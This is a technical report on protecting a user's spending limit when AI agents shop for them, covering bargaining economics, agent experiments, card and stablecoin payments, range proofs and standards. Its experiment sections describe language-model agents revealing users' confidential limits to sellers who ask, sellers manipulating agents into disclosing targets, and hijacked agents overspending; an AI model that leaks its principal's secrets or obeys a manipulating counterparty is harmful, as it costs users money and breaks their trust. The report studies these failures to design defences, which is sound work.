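The argument assumes that every buyer wants to appear to have a high limit. Buyers who want a low price would rather appear to have a low one, and Ali and colleagues analyse that case. If buyers can either reveal their exact limit or say nothing, the shop might assume that silence means a limit of $200, so everyone reveals their limit and pays all of it. Everyone might instead stay silent and pay $100, as before.

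This all-or-nothing choice never leaves any buyer better off than having no disclosure at all. A buyer who reveals a limit of L pays L, so buyers whose limits are above the price for silent buyers prefer to stay silent. Because the silent group always includes the buyers with the highest limits, the shop never has a reason to charge that group less than $100.

Buyers can do better if they can prove that their limit lies in a range. Ali and colleagues divide buyers into groups with limits of $100 to $200, $50 to $100, $25 to $50 and so on, and each buyer proves which group they belong to. The shop earns the most from each group by charging the lower end of its range, so everyone buys. The average buyer gains $33.33 instead of $25, and the shop earns $66.67 per buyer instead of $50.

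This arrangement doesn't unravel. A buyer with a limit of $101 pays $100 in the top group, but would pay $101 after revealing the exact limit. A buyer with a limit of $150 can't join the group that pays $50, because that would require proving a false statement. If someone proves a different range, the shop assumes their limit is the top of that range and charges that amount.

An agent could prove its group with two range proofs, one for each end of the group's range. But Ali and colleagues assume that buyers can prove what the shoes are worth to them, whereas a mandate proves only what the user signed. Someone who values the shoes at $200 could sign a limit of $60 and pay $50. A shop that expected this would stop giving the discount. Faking a high limit is riskier, because a user who signs a $1,000 mandate to get better service lets a hijacked agent spend up to $1,000.

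With competing sellers, even all-or-nothing disclosure can help buyers. In Ali and colleagues' example, two shops sell different products and each buyer must choose one. Buyers with a strong preference reveal it only to the shop they like less, which has to cut its price to attract them. Their favourite shop must then compete with that low price. Buyers with weaker preferences reveal them to both shops. Nobody pays more than 1 unit, compared with the 2 units each shop would charge without disclosure. However, these buyers reveal their tastes rather than a spending limit.

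Unravelling can also fail because a buyer has no evidence to show, because disclosure is costly, or because sellers don't draw the right conclusion from silence. As long as few agents can make range proofs, silence may just mean that an agent lacks the software. This protection would weaken as proofs became common. A lasting solution is for all agents to prove only that their limit covers the price in a signed offer they have accepted. Refusing to prove "at least $500" would then reveal nothing about the limit, provided that users couldn't override the rule to get better service.

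### Experiments with shopping and bargaining agents

An agent can also reveal its limit in conversation. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real products, as both buyers and sellers. The buyer's limit ranged from 80% of the wholesale price to 120% of the retail price. Buyers had instructions not to reveal it unless necessary, but many did as soon as the seller asked. Some sellers then raised their offers towards the stated limit, even above the retail price, and the buyers accepted.

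Limits above what the product should cost also affected prices. Buyers with high limits tended to accept the first affordable offer, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest limit than at the lowest. Hiding the limit from the seller would not prevent this, because the buyer's own model was using it. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones, such as GPT-4.1 and o3, never paid more than the retail price.

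More recent models still reveal their users' limits. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models in 1,435 negotiations each, over matters such as refunds, bills and second-hand sales. The agents disclosed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

Liu scored outcomes from 0, for a deal exactly at the limit, to 1, for the best deal a faithful agent could get. A simple rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the score fell to 0.00. The other side was a program that always offered the stated limit and then refused to move. Liu notes that this program is harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know.

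*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models use this knowledge. Ten recent models bargained over a single item, with separate copies of the same model as buyer and seller. In one condition, both sides knew only that some price would benefit both, which is close to what a seller learns from a proof that L covers its costs. In another, both knew the buyer's value and the seller's cost exactly.

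When the seller made a single offer that the buyer could only accept or reject, full information raised GPT-5.1 sellers' share of the gains from 68.8% to 97.3%. If a pair of shoes costs the shop $100 and the buyer's limit is $200, those shares correspond to prices of about $169 and $197. When the buyer made the only offer, full information cut the seller's share from 27.4% to 0.4%, because the buyer knew the seller's cost.

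Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to the seller alone. When the seller made the only offer, its average gain was higher for all ten models than when both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer made the only offer, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten. An online shop normally names the price and doesn't expect a counteroffer, so ordinary shopping resembles the first case, where a leaked limit helps the seller most.

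An agent can reveal a limit without ever mentioning a number. *When Agents Shop for You* compared two ways of instructing an agent to buy headphones. Some agents received a confidential maximum, and others received only a description of the user, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile. Another model then read each of the 720 conversations and estimated the most the buyer would pay:

| Intended maximum | Average estimate, confidential number | Average estimate, description only |
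|---|---|---|
| $50 | $111 | $88 |
| $200 | $185 | $260 |
| $500 | $222 | $510 |

The estimate rose by 21 cents for each extra dollar in the intended maximum when the agent had a confidential number, and by a full dollar when it had a description of the user. Removing every mention of the user's job, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts barely helped. The estimate still rose by 93 cents, because the clues were in how the agent shopped. An agent acting for the student worried about a $40 price difference, while one acting for the audiophile asked about technical details and did not object to $399.99.

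All the agents in that test ran on one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the seller's prices were nearly fixed, so the study measured what a seller could infer, not what buyers paid. The researchers suggest that an intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic request before the agent contacts a seller, but the agent would then be less able to choose products that suit the user.

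### An agent that states its limit

Cryptography can't protect a limit that the agent writes in a message. If the agent writes "I can go up to $200", the seller can quote $200, and a valid proof at that price will confirm that the agent can pay it.

Hiding a signed limit of $200 helps an agent that says nothing about its limit or claims it can't go above $150. A seller that could read the mandate would see the $200 limit, but a proof that a $150 purchase is within the limit is consistent with a limit of either $150 or $200.

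The best protection is to keep L out of the language model, since a model can't repeat a number it never received. Instructions to keep L secret are less reliable. Liu tested remedies on only one model, and neither better prompts nor a guard written in code did much to increase the share of negotiations that reached the right outcome without breaching the user's trust.

Ordinary software can hold the mandate, compare L with the price and make the proof, while the model works with a lower target, such as $150. If a seller gets the model to reveal the target, the user loses some bargaining power but the limit stays secret. For a $180 pair, the model could pass the signed offer to the software, which would apply the user's rules to decide whether to buy. The software must not answer queries from the model about other prices, because a seller that had manipulated the model could use it to ask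 the same ten questions.

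## Fit with card networks and stablecoin payments

Card payments already hide the limit a bank sets for a cardholder from the seller, who submits an amount and gets an approval or a decline. The card issuer can often enforce an agent's spending limit the same way, without a zero-knowledge proof. With stablecoins, no card issuer approves each payment, so the user needs another way to enforce the limit.

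### A card authorisation

Suppose the agent pays for the $199 sneakers with a credit card that has $3,000 of credit left:

1. The seller sends the card details and the amount to its payment processor.
2. The processor puts them into a standard message and sends it to the card network.
3. The network identifies the card issuer from the first digits of the card number and forwards the message.
4. The card issuer checks that the card is active, that $199 is within the available credit and that the payment doesn't look fraudulent. It then reserves $199.
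5. The approval goes back through the network and the processor to the seller, usually within a second or two of the first message.

The seller collects the reserved money later, often when it ships the shoes, and never sees the $3,000. If the card issuer or the network also knows L, it can compare L with the price during the same check, and the seller still gets a yes or no.

A card issuer's response can reveal more than whether a payment was approved. The seller can learn from a decline code whether the card lacked funds or the amount was over a limit. Many debit and prepaid cards in the US also allow partial approvals. If a seller requests $250 from a card with $200 on it, the issuer may approve $200, which reveals the exact balance. An issuer that enforces an agent's limit should therefore turn off partial approvals and use a general decline code. A seller could still search for the limit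 with repeated requests, but this looks like card testing, in which thieves try out stolen card numbers, and the issuer may block the card.

### Payment tokens for agents

A payment token stands in for a card number, and its creator can restrict it to one seller, one amount and a short time. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes how this works in ChatGPT. After the buyer chooses a saved card at checkout, OpenAI sends the card details to the seller's payment processor with an "allowance", which names the seller, the checkout session, an expiry time and a maximum amount. The processor returns a single-use token, which OpenAI passes to the seller. The spec's example sets the maximum to the checkout total, so for the sneakers it would be 19900, not 20000.

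Stripe's version, the shared payment token, does show the seller a maximum. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* has a maximum of $10.00 and expires 24 hours after creation. The seller can also see the cardholder's name and how much of the maximum it has already charged. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to the transaction total, so the seller learns nothing from it beyond the price it quoted. A developer who mistakenly put the user's limit, L, in this field would reveal it to the seller and let the seller charge up to that amount.

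According to the website Legal Context Protocol, Mastercard's agent tokens come with a changing verification code that fits into the standard card fields, so sellers don't have to write new software. Those fields hold a card number, an expiry date and a security code, but not a spending limit. Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme also uses tokens and lets users set spending limits. Agent platforms send Visa data about purchases so that it can apply those limits.

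| Token | Who receives a maximum | What the maximum is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's delegated payment | Payment processor | Order total |
| Stripe's shared payment token | Stripe and the seller | Order total |
| Mastercard's agent token with Verifiable Intent | Network | User's limit |
| Visa's token | Visa | User's limit |

A token for the order total hides the spending limit L from the seller, but the total still has to be compared with L. If a hijacked agent could set the token's maximum itself, it could request a token for $900 regardless of L. The comparison therefore has to happen in ordinary software that the agent's language model cannot influence, or at an independent party such as AP2's credential provider.

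### Where a proof would add something

A seller that processes its own payments may itself want to verify the user's mandate, perhaps because it would bear the loss if the user disputed the charge. A range proof would let it do so without seeing the spending limit L. If the seller relies on the credential provider's check, it needs only a token for $199.

A proof could also help a shop that makes shoes to order confirm the agent's permission before cutting the leather. A card authorisation is stronger evidence because it also reserves the money, but the reservation often lapses after about a week. If the shoes take a month, a proof would show that the user allowed the price without tying up $199 of credit, but it would not show that the user will still have the money. Before negotiation there is no price to check, so a shop could ask only for proof of something like "at least $500". Agents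 should refuse such requests because they start the unravelling described earlier.

Some users may want to hide the spending limit L from the network too. A company whose agent buys supplies could sign a commitment to its limit, and the network could check each price against that commitment. The network would still see every purchase, so it would know the limit was at least as high as the largest one.

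### Messages and fraud checks

Many card systems use a message format called ISO 8583, in which a variable-length field typically holds at most 999 bytes. A 608-byte Bulletproof would fit, but the 1,280-byte proof with a BBS signature and Vega's 108 kB proof would not. Every company that handles the message would also have to forward the field containing the proof.

Computing time is a smaller problem. Verifying the BBS version takes an estimated 5 to 12 milliseconds, while the authorisation takes a second or two. At 10,000 purchases a second and 10 milliseconds each, a network would need about 100 processor cores.

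The card issuer could instead check the proof before the authorisation, in 3-D Secure, the protocol it uses to authenticate online shoppers. 3-D Secure messages have room for several kilobytes of extra data, and the later authorisation would need only a short reference to the result. EMVCo says its work on agents may lead it to enhance 3-D Secure, among other technologies. Its director of technology reports that the next major version of 3-D Secure may come with a release model that allows more frequent updates (Aygen, 2026).

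Fraud departments generally want more data. OpenAI requires risk signals with every card it sends to a processor, and Stripe may give sellers scores for five risks, including that the card is stolen or that a bot is using it. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* describes plans to monitor each agent continuously, using identity and transaction signals.

If a customer who normally signs limits of $200 signs one for $9,000, an attacker may be involved. The signer can watch for this because it sees L. The agent could also prove that L is at most a public ceiling, such as $1,000. This second comparison would add 64 bytes to a 608-byte Bulletproof, and would reveal very little about any customer if the same ceiling applied to all of them.

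### Disputes

AP2 lets the parties to a dispute combine the mandates and receipts to show what the user approved and what each company saw. If the user disputes the $199 charge and says the agent had no permission to spend that much, the card network's adjudicator can read the maximum of 20000 in an ordinary mandate.

If the limit is hidden, the seller can give the adjudicator the proof it received at checkout. A Fiat–Shamir proof needs no live challenge, so the adjudicator can verify it months later and confirm that $199 was within the signed limit without learning L.

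The adjudicator needs to know L only if the parties disagree about what the limit was, for example if the user claims to have approved $150. Someone then reveals L and the random number r, and the adjudicator checks that L·G + r·H equals C, which is enough because the commitment is binding.

Someone also has to keep r for as long as the user can dispute the charge, which is often about four months for cards. If only the agent has it, a software fault or a hijacked agent could make the dispute impossible to resolve. The trusted surface could keep a copy, or it could encrypt L and r for the network's dispute department and put the ciphertext in the mandate.

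AP2 leaves the rules for storing and retrieving evidence to others. FIDO's Kaushik expects standards to improve dispute handling by providing "structured, portable evidence of user intent". If a commitment hides the spending limit, such a standard would also have to specify who can demand that a party open the commitment.

### Consent to an amount and a payee

In Europe, a directive called PSD2 requires strong customer authentication, such as a fingerprint on a registered phone, for most electronic payments. Online, the authentication must apply to a specific amount and payee that the user can see, which is called *dynamic linking*. For example, in a sample AP2 request to buy a rabbit, the wallet displays the seller's name, the item and "USD 150.00", and the user's signature covers these details.

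A user who approves spending up to $200 at any of three shops and then leaves has not seen the final price or payee. This is true whether the limit is shown openly or a proof shows only that a $199 purchase is within it. Hiding the limit adds a problem for the card issuer, which may have to show that it authenticated the user correctly without being able to read the amount the user approved.

When the final amount is unknown, as with a hotel bill, PSD2 lets the user authenticate the exact amount that the card issuer will block. It also lets sellers collect later payments under an agreement that the user authenticated at the start. The user can then claim a refund within eight weeks if the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. The opened limit would be useful evidence of what they expected.

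Existing software may not support these options for agents. Worldpay, a payment processor, accepts tokens from OpenAI's agents only for guest card payments, without 3-D Secure or exemptions from strong authentication. Mastercard leaves dispute resolution and the mapping to PSD2 outside the scope of Verifiable Intent. Asking the user to approve the $199 purchase is safest, but the user then has to be available when the agent finds the shoes.

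### Adding a proof to AP2

Anyone can define a new condition for AP2 mandates. The definition needs a unique name, a list of fields that states which ones the agent may hide, and a method for checking the condition. A hidden limit could use this definition:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | com.example.checkout.committed_max |
| Fields that the trusted surface signs | USD, the commitment C and a range of 32 bits |
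| What the agent adds | A range proof for C − p·G, tied to this checkout |
| Check | Confirm the currency, calculate C − p·G and verify the proof |

The checkout mandate is the best place for this condition because the seller already receives that mandate, which has no standard price condition. The payment mandate can keep its ordinary maximum for the credential provider, provided the seller never receives it in readable form. As with hash chains, the trusted surface has to calculate C itself. It then gives r to the agent privately.

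Once the seller has produced a checkout, the agent would put the range proof in the closed mandate, where the agent's signature covers it. The definition also has to specify where the verifier finds the price, because AP2 doesn't fix the contents of a checkout. AP2's sample checkout gives the total in dollars, as 199.0, whereas the limit is in cents.

A seller with older software would not recognise the new condition. AP2 requires verifiers to treat any unknown condition as failed, because a verifier that ignored it might ignore the user's limit. The seller then returns an "unresolved constraint" error, which can prompt the user to approve the purchase directly. If the user is asleep when the last pair goes on sale, the agent may miss the chance to buy it.

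If the new condition had its own disclosure, the agent could avoid this error by revealing the condition only to sellers that support it. Hiding a limit is normally dangerous, but a hijacked agent would gain nothing here because the credential provider still enforces the ordinary maximum in the payment mandate.

Hiding L from the credential provider and the network would be much harder, because the commitment would have to replace the ordinary maximum. Both would need new software before the agent could make its first purchase. AP2 also allows other credential formats, so a mandate could use BBS signatures, but every verifier would have to support the format.

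### Verifiable Intent and the standards groups

Mastercard's stated principle of "no novel cryptography" makes range proofs and BBS signatures a poor fit for Verifiable Intent. The principle makes sense for a card network, which can read the limit and check it with software that banks already use. A hash chain would fit the principle better, since it needs only a hash function.

Outsiders can still suggest new conditions. In an internet draft updated in August 2026, Douglas Borthwick and Michael Msebenzi propose a family of "environment" conditions for Mastercard's framework. Someone could propose a proof-based condition the same way, but Mastercard would have to relax its principle to adopt it.

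The future of both frameworks now depends largely on the FIDO Alliance. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards for agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Both contributions went to its Payments Technical Working Group, which has chairs from Mastercard and Visa. A separate group on agent authentication has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, according to Help Net Security. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* says the specifications are still in development and that members will evaluate and further develop the contributions, so the final format for conditions could differ from AP2's.

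A shared format would make a proof more useful. Kaushik warns that without coordination, protocols will diverge in how they represent consent and constraints. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. If so, developers might have to define the same proof several times.

EMVCo is working on a Digital Payment Credential, a signed record of a payment card that a user keeps in a phone wallet. In June, EMVCo (2026) published a draft of the credential's data format for comment. The credential should support dynamic linking and tie a card to a particular device, and EMVCo is also investigating whether the credential could start payments. AP2's sample request for the rabbit already uses such a credential. The wallet reveals the card's last four digits, the network and an identifier, and hides the other fields.

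Hiding the limit doesn't require changing this credential, which identifies the card for a long period. The limit belongs in the mandate that the user signs with the credential's key for one task.

### What x402 exposes

x402 is a protocol for paying over the web, usually in stablecoins. Coinbase introduced it in 2025, and AP2 includes a sample in which an agent uses it while the user is absent. A purchase works as follows:

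1. The agent requests something from a seller's server.
2. The server replies with the web's "402 Payment Required" code, the price, the accepted token and the seller's address.
3. The agent signs a payment for that exact amount and sends it to the server.
4. The server passes the payment to a *facilitator*, a service that checks it and submits it to the blockchain.
5. The server delivers the goods or data once it accepts the payment.

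The signed payment for the sneakers contains the price of $199 but not the spending limit L. The blockchain makes the amount, both addresses and the time public, and the seller can look up how much money the buyer's address holds. If the user put exactly $200 in a separate wallet to restrict the agent, the balance reveals the limit even if the agent uses a range proof.

The seller normally sees the payer's address only after quoting a price, but it can recognise the same address on the next visit. Using a new address for each purchase helps only if nobody can trace where its money came from. x402 also describes an "upto" scheme for usage-based charges, where the agent authorises a maximum and the seller collects what it is owed. The seller needs to see that maximum, so the agent should base it on the seller's estimate instead of the user's limit.

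A seller paid in stablecoins has little reason to ask for proof of a spending limit. USDC's issuer, Circle, doesn't approve individual payments, and the buyer can't reverse a completed transfer through a card dispute. The seller can therefore ship the shoes without checking whether the agent overspent. The limit protects only the user, so it must be enforced before the transfer.

The simplest option is a wallet service that is given the spending limit L and signs only payments up to L. This service plays the role of AP2's credential provider. If the agent holds the wallet's only key, no one can stop it from sending the entire balance.

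### Checking the limit in a smart contract

A user who doesn't want to rely on a wallet service can keep the money in a smart contract that enforces the limit. The contract stores the commitment C and the agent's public key. To pay, the agent submits the price p, the seller's address, the hash of the order, a signature and a range proof. The contract calculates C − p·G, checks the signature and the proof, and transfers the money.

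The user put C in the contract, so the agent doesn't have to prove that anyone signed the limit, which is the hardest part of the card version. Anyone can see that the purchases come from the same contract, but the contract's address would reveal that anyway.

Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Verifying a Groth16 proof usually takes four pairings, which use 181,000 gas, and each public value, such as the price, adds about 6,000. Verifying a 32-bit Bulletproof takes no pairings but about 80 curve-point multiplications at 6,000 gas each, or about 480,000 gas. An ordinary USDC transfer uses roughly 50,000 gas in total.

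The dollar figures here assume a gas price of one billionth of an ether and an ether price of $3,000:

| Check | Additional gas | Cost | Can the public read L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the price with a stored limit | about 2,000 | under 1 cent | Yes |
| Verify approval from a service that knows L | about 5,000 | 1.5 cents | No |
| Hash chains, one per digit | about 10,000 | 3 cents | Not directly |
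| Groth16 proof | about 200,000 | 60 cents | No |
| Bulletproof | about 500,000 | $1.50 | No |

The hash chains are cheap, but repeated purchases may show which of the signer's prepared numbers each proof uses, which can reveal some of the limit's digits. The data alone for Vega's 108 kB proof would cost more than four million gas, or over $12. A developer could reduce this cost with a short Groth16 proof that the larger proof is valid.

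An extra 60 cents may be acceptable for a pair of sneakers, but not for the data requests x402 also serves, which cost a cent or less. Networks built on Ethereum, such as Base, can be a hundred times cheaper, which would cut the Groth16 check to 0.6 cents, but even that could exceed the price of a request. The facilitator usually pays for gas in x402, so it might refuse payments with expensive checks.

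A contract can also enforce a hidden budget. After each purchase, it replaces C with C − p·G. In the grocery example, the commitment contains $75 after the first three purchases, so the agent cannot make a valid proof for the $80 basket. The blockchain puts the purchases in order, so the agent cannot reuse an old balance, and no signer has to issue a new token after each purchase. Anyone can add up the $225 already spent, but only the agent and the user know that $75 of the budget is left, as long as the contract holds more than $75.

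## Standards, hardware, software flaws and quantum attack

Of these tools for checking spending limits, only SD-JWT has a published standard, and an SD-JWT has to reveal the limit to whoever compares it with the price. The tools that hide the limit are drafts, research prototypes or products without a formal standard.

### Published standards and drafts

The IETF published SD-JWT, by Fett and colleagues, as RFC 9901 on 19 November 2025. It is a Proposed Standard, the first of the IETF's two levels and the one where most internet protocols stay. A companion document, *SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials (SD-JWT VC)* (Terbu, Fett and Campbell, 2026), adds rules for using the format in credentials. It is still a draft, last revised in August 2026, and an IETF area director has been evaluating it since July.

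BBS is further from completion. It is being developed at the IRTF, the IETF's research counterpart, whose documents are not standards. Looker and colleagues' main draft expired on 12 July 2026, and there seems to be no newer version. Drafts often lapse and are later renewed, but for now chip makers have no current text to build to. Kalos and Bernstein's extension, which links a signed limit to a commitment, is valid until 28 December.

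W3C's *Data Integrity BBS Cryptosuites v1.0*, which applies BBS to web credentials, has been a Candidate Recommendation Draft since at least April 2026. The W3C group's January minutes describe a lack of dedicated editors as a major impediment.

Bormann (2026), an individual proposal from June, describes a credential format that comes close to supporting a hidden spending limit. The holder sends fresh commitments to selected BBS fields and attaches further proofs about them, one of which could be a range proof.

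There appears to be no formal standard for a stand-alone range proof. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) gives guidelines on zero-knowledge proofs, and an earlier draft lists proving a property of a hidden attribute as the first use. But two programmers who followed the guidelines separately would be unlikely to produce compatible Bulletproofs. *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2025) specifies Schnorr-type proofs, from which a developer could build the bit-by-bit range proof. Schlesinger and Katz specify such a proof, but only for their credit tokens. The cryptocurrency Monero has nevertheless relied on Bulletproofs since 2018.

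Longfellow is also in use before its specification is final. Frigo and shelat posted a new draft on 22 July 2026, four months after the previous one lapsed. In *libZK*, a set of slides presented the same day, Frigo, shelat and colleagues (2026) plan to split the draft into one document on the proof system and another on its parameters. The circuits, including any for spending limits, would go into a third document, whose venue is still undecided. Manu Sporny, who works on credential standards at W3C, estimated in August 2025 that the system could become a standard in one to two years if it built on the BBS drafts, according to his notes on a meeting with its designers.

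| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Latest document |
|---|---|---|
| SD-JWT | Published standard | RFC 9901, November 2025 |
| SD-JWT credential profile | Draft in review | Revision 18, August 2026 |
| BBS signatures | Expired draft | Revision 10, January 2026 |
| BBS with committed disclosure | Draft | Revision 3, June 2026 |
| BBS for web credentials | Draft | W3C Candidate Recommendation Draft, April 2026 |
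| Bulletproofs | Deployed in Monero, no formal standard | Research paper, 2017 |
| Longfellow | Deployed for age checks, draft specification | Revision 2, July 2026 |
| Crescent, Vega, OpenAC | Research prototypes | Papers and code |

Research is ahead of the draft standards. A BBS proof still leaks the signer's public key, which reveals the user's agent provider to the seller. *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) describes a fix. The agent transforms its signature so that it verifies under a random public key, then proves that this key is a disguised version of one on the seller's list. With 64 trusted signers on the list, the presentation is under 5 kB. The method does not work with the salted hashes in an SD-JWT.

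### European digital identity wallets

An EU regulation requires every member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. European banks will have to accept these wallets for strong customer authentication about a year later, so people could commonly use the wallets to approve an agent's mandate.

The regulation also requires that nobody, including the signer, can use the technical framework to track what people do with a credential. The first wallets meet this requirement only in part. They rely on batches of single-use credentials with ordinary signatures, according to *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026). Two shops that compare records find no signature in common, but the signer has seen every signature in the batch, so a shop and the signer can identify the user together.

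A group of cryptographers made this criticism in June 2024 and urged the European Commission to adopt anonymous credentials such as BBS. The secure hardware in phones supported only ECDSA, so a month later the *Follow-up to Cryptographers' Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (2024) instead recommended keeping ECDSA for both the signer and the phone and proving in zero knowledge that the signatures are valid, as Longfellow does. It also recommended a plainer format for the signed data, because encodings such as JSON make these proofs slow. AP2's mandates are nearly the opposite, with JSON inside base64url inside more JSON.

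The Commission responded by opening a public discussion and planning a technical specification on zero-knowledge proofs, which *ARF Technical Specifications* lists among the drafts due by August 2025. In the discussion, Spain's data protection authority recommended considering such proofs as the default for every transaction (AEPD's *Response to ARF Discussion topics*), while a German architecture proposal, BMI's *Privacy and Security*, left them out. In version 2.4 of its wallet architecture, quoted by Frigo and colleagues, the Commission accepts the cryptographers' main point, calling zero-knowledge proofs "the only viable mitigation" for tracking by signers when credentials use salted hashes.

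That has not yet changed the wallets. Bormann and Lehmann place two designs in a second version of the wallets, one using BBS credentials tied to an ECDSA key in the phone and the other using ECDSA for both the credential and the key. ETSI, a European standards body, published a feasibility study, *Selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs applied to Electronic Attestation of Attributes* (2025), and is now standardising both designs. Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* reports that the architecture has moved to testing and rollout, with only small updates to follow.

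Age checks are the exception, because the specification for the EU's age-verification app adopts Longfellow as an experimental feature. An app can fall back to an ordinary presentation where a website does not support Longfellow. Flamini and colleagues think age checks are the right place to start, because they need strong privacy but less security than opening a bank account. A spending limit is harder because it needs both privacy from the seller and bank-level security.

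Moro argues in *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption* that neither market obstruction nor indifference to privacy fully explains the delay in adoption. New designs also have to fit existing institutions and technology, including hardware.

### Secure chips and security modules

Wallets for national identity need the "high" level of assurance, the strictest in EU law. According to Bormann and Lehmann, this requires using cryptography from a list of agreed mechanisms kept by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and tying the credential to a key inside certified hardware. Phones' secure chips support only ECDSA on the P-256 curve.

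Banks and card networks keep their signing keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers. Many buyers require certification under the US standard FIPS 140-3, which allows only approved algorithms in a module's approved mode. ECDSA and the newer quantum-resistant signature ML-DSA are approved, but BBS is not. A supplier could add BBS as custom code, but its customers would then be using their most valuable keys outside the approved mode.

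BBS must therefore pass through several stages in order, starting with a finished standard. An IRTF document may not be enough. Elfors explains in *Selective disclosure and zero knowledge proofs* that public-sector use in the EU would require a standard from a recognised body such as ETSI or ISO.

The range proof needs no new chip. Bormann and Lehmann point out that the secret keys are used only for two signatures, the signer's on the credential and the device's on the verifier's random number. The zero-knowledge proof takes those signatures as inputs and can run in ordinary software. It still needs a standard and, for high assurance, must be on the approved list.

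Flamini and colleagues give rough estimates for combinations of the two signatures:

| Signer | Device | Method for the device's signature | Time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBS | BLS or Schnorr | Schnorr-type proof | 10 ms | 1 kB |
| BBS | ECDSA | Schnorr-type proof | 350 ms | 125 kB |
| BBS | ECDSA | Simple circuit | 350 ms | 1.5 kB |
| ECDSA | ECDSA | Complex circuit | 400 ms | 300 kB |

Hiding a limit would add roughly 0.9 kB to the BBS combinations, for the commitment, its link to the signature and a Bulletproof. Only the last combination lets signers keep their present hardware. The first has by far the lowest overhead but requires new hardware support on both sides.

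That support would require only a few simple functions. Slides by HPI from 2024 sketch a chip that creates a key, commits to a random number and later returns that number plus the challenge times the key. This is Schnorr's protocol with the secret key kept inside the chip. Some security chips in computers already have a similar interface, but its original version has security shortcomings, and it would need a different curve for BBS.

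### Failures in proof software

An implementation of a mathematically sound proof system can still accept false statements if a programmer leaves a required input out of a hash. In April 2022, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a group of such flaws, called "Frozen Heart", in several libraries, including Bulletproofs code from the bank ING.

The toy Schnorr proof shows why the Fiat–Shamir hash has to cover the statement being proved. Suppose it covers only the first message and leaves out y:

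1. The forger picks 18 as the first message without working out which power of 2 it is. The hash gives a challenge of 4.
2. The forger picks a reply of 1.
3. The forger solves the seller's equation, 2^1 = 18 × y^4, for y. The answer is 13.

The proof passes because both sides leave a remainder of 2, even though the forger never knew the secret exponent that produces 13. Including y in the hash prevents this, because any change to y then changes the challenge.

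In the affected Bulletproofs libraries, the missing value was the commitment to the hidden number. A forger could build the proof first and then calculate a matching commitment, almost always to an enormous number outside the range. Trail of Bits traced the error to the original Bulletproofs paper, which was then corrected.

A signed limit happens to block this particular attack, because the forger cannot choose the committed number, and the signature has already fixed L and the seller has fixed p. For an agent with a $200 limit to buy shoes for $201, the committed number would have to match L − p, exactly −100 cents, by luck.

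The signature does not help if the value missing from the hash is part of the proof itself. In April 2025, researchers found this flaw in Solana, a blockchain with an option for hiding payment amounts. Its verification program omitted some values from the hash, so an attacker could have forged proofs to create unlimited amounts of certain tokens or withdraw other people's. Solana's operators installed a fix within days, before announcing the problem.

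A second flaw was found in June in an OR-proof about transfer fees. In an OR-proof, the prover chooses one of the two challenges, and the program left that challenge out of a later hash. Solana disabled the whole proof program. Nobody is known to have exploited either flaw, but a contract that released money based on such a proof could have lost all of it.

By March 2026, three reviews of Longfellow had found nothing wrong with its proof scheme, according to slides by Frigo and colleagues. By July, its developers had rewritten it in Rust, commissioned or received dozens of reviews by AI, and formalised parts of it in languages that let a computer check the reasoning. They also argue that it is easier to audit than its rivals. Its two main parts take about 1,100 lines of code each, compared with more than 11,000 for a library for BLS12-381, the curve BBS uses. But the flaw that Cook found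 was in a circuit, and every new credential format needs a new circuit.

Payment software without zero-knowledge proofs can also have security flaws. A July 2026 audit found 14 vulnerabilities in the reference code for AP2 version 0.2.0, whose mandates use only ordinary signatures and hashes. Developers tend to copy reference code, so its errors can spread into products.

### Quantum forgery and old secrets

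A large quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm, which recovers a secret number x from the public point x·V. This would affect forgery and secrecy differently.

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could calculate the signer's private key from the public key and sign a mandate for $1 million. This works against both BBS and ECDSA, so AP2's present mandates could be forged too. A dishonest agent with such a computer could instead find the number k for which H = k·G. It could then open its commitment to any limit, as anyone can in the toy version, and its Bulletproof would pass.

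Neither method lets anyone spend under an old mandate. AP2's sample mandate expires after an hour, so it would be useless for purchases by the time someone built a quantum computer in 2035. Signers would need to switch to quantum-resistant signatures before such a computer exists, and records kept as evidence would need protection against later forgeries.

Secrecy has to last longer, because a seller can store today's proofs and attack them in ten years, perhaps to study how a company's purchasing limits have changed. A Pedersen commitment would still reveal nothing about L, however much computing power the seller had. BBS proofs and Bulletproofs share this property. Bormann and Lehmann describe this as "PQC-privacy, but classic soundness", meaning that quantum computers threaten the proof's reliability but not its secrecy.

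The limit is most vulnerable to quantum attack where it is encrypted. The trusted surface has to send L and r to the agent, and an eavesdropper could record that message. If the mandate contains L and r encrypted for a card network's dispute department, every seller that receives it can keep a copy. Both the message and the encrypted copy in the mandate need quantum-resistant encryption from the start. The salts in an SD-JWT are safer. A quantum search would cut the work of testing one guess from 3 × 10^38 hashes to about 2 × 10^19, but at a million hashes a second this would still take some 600,000 years.

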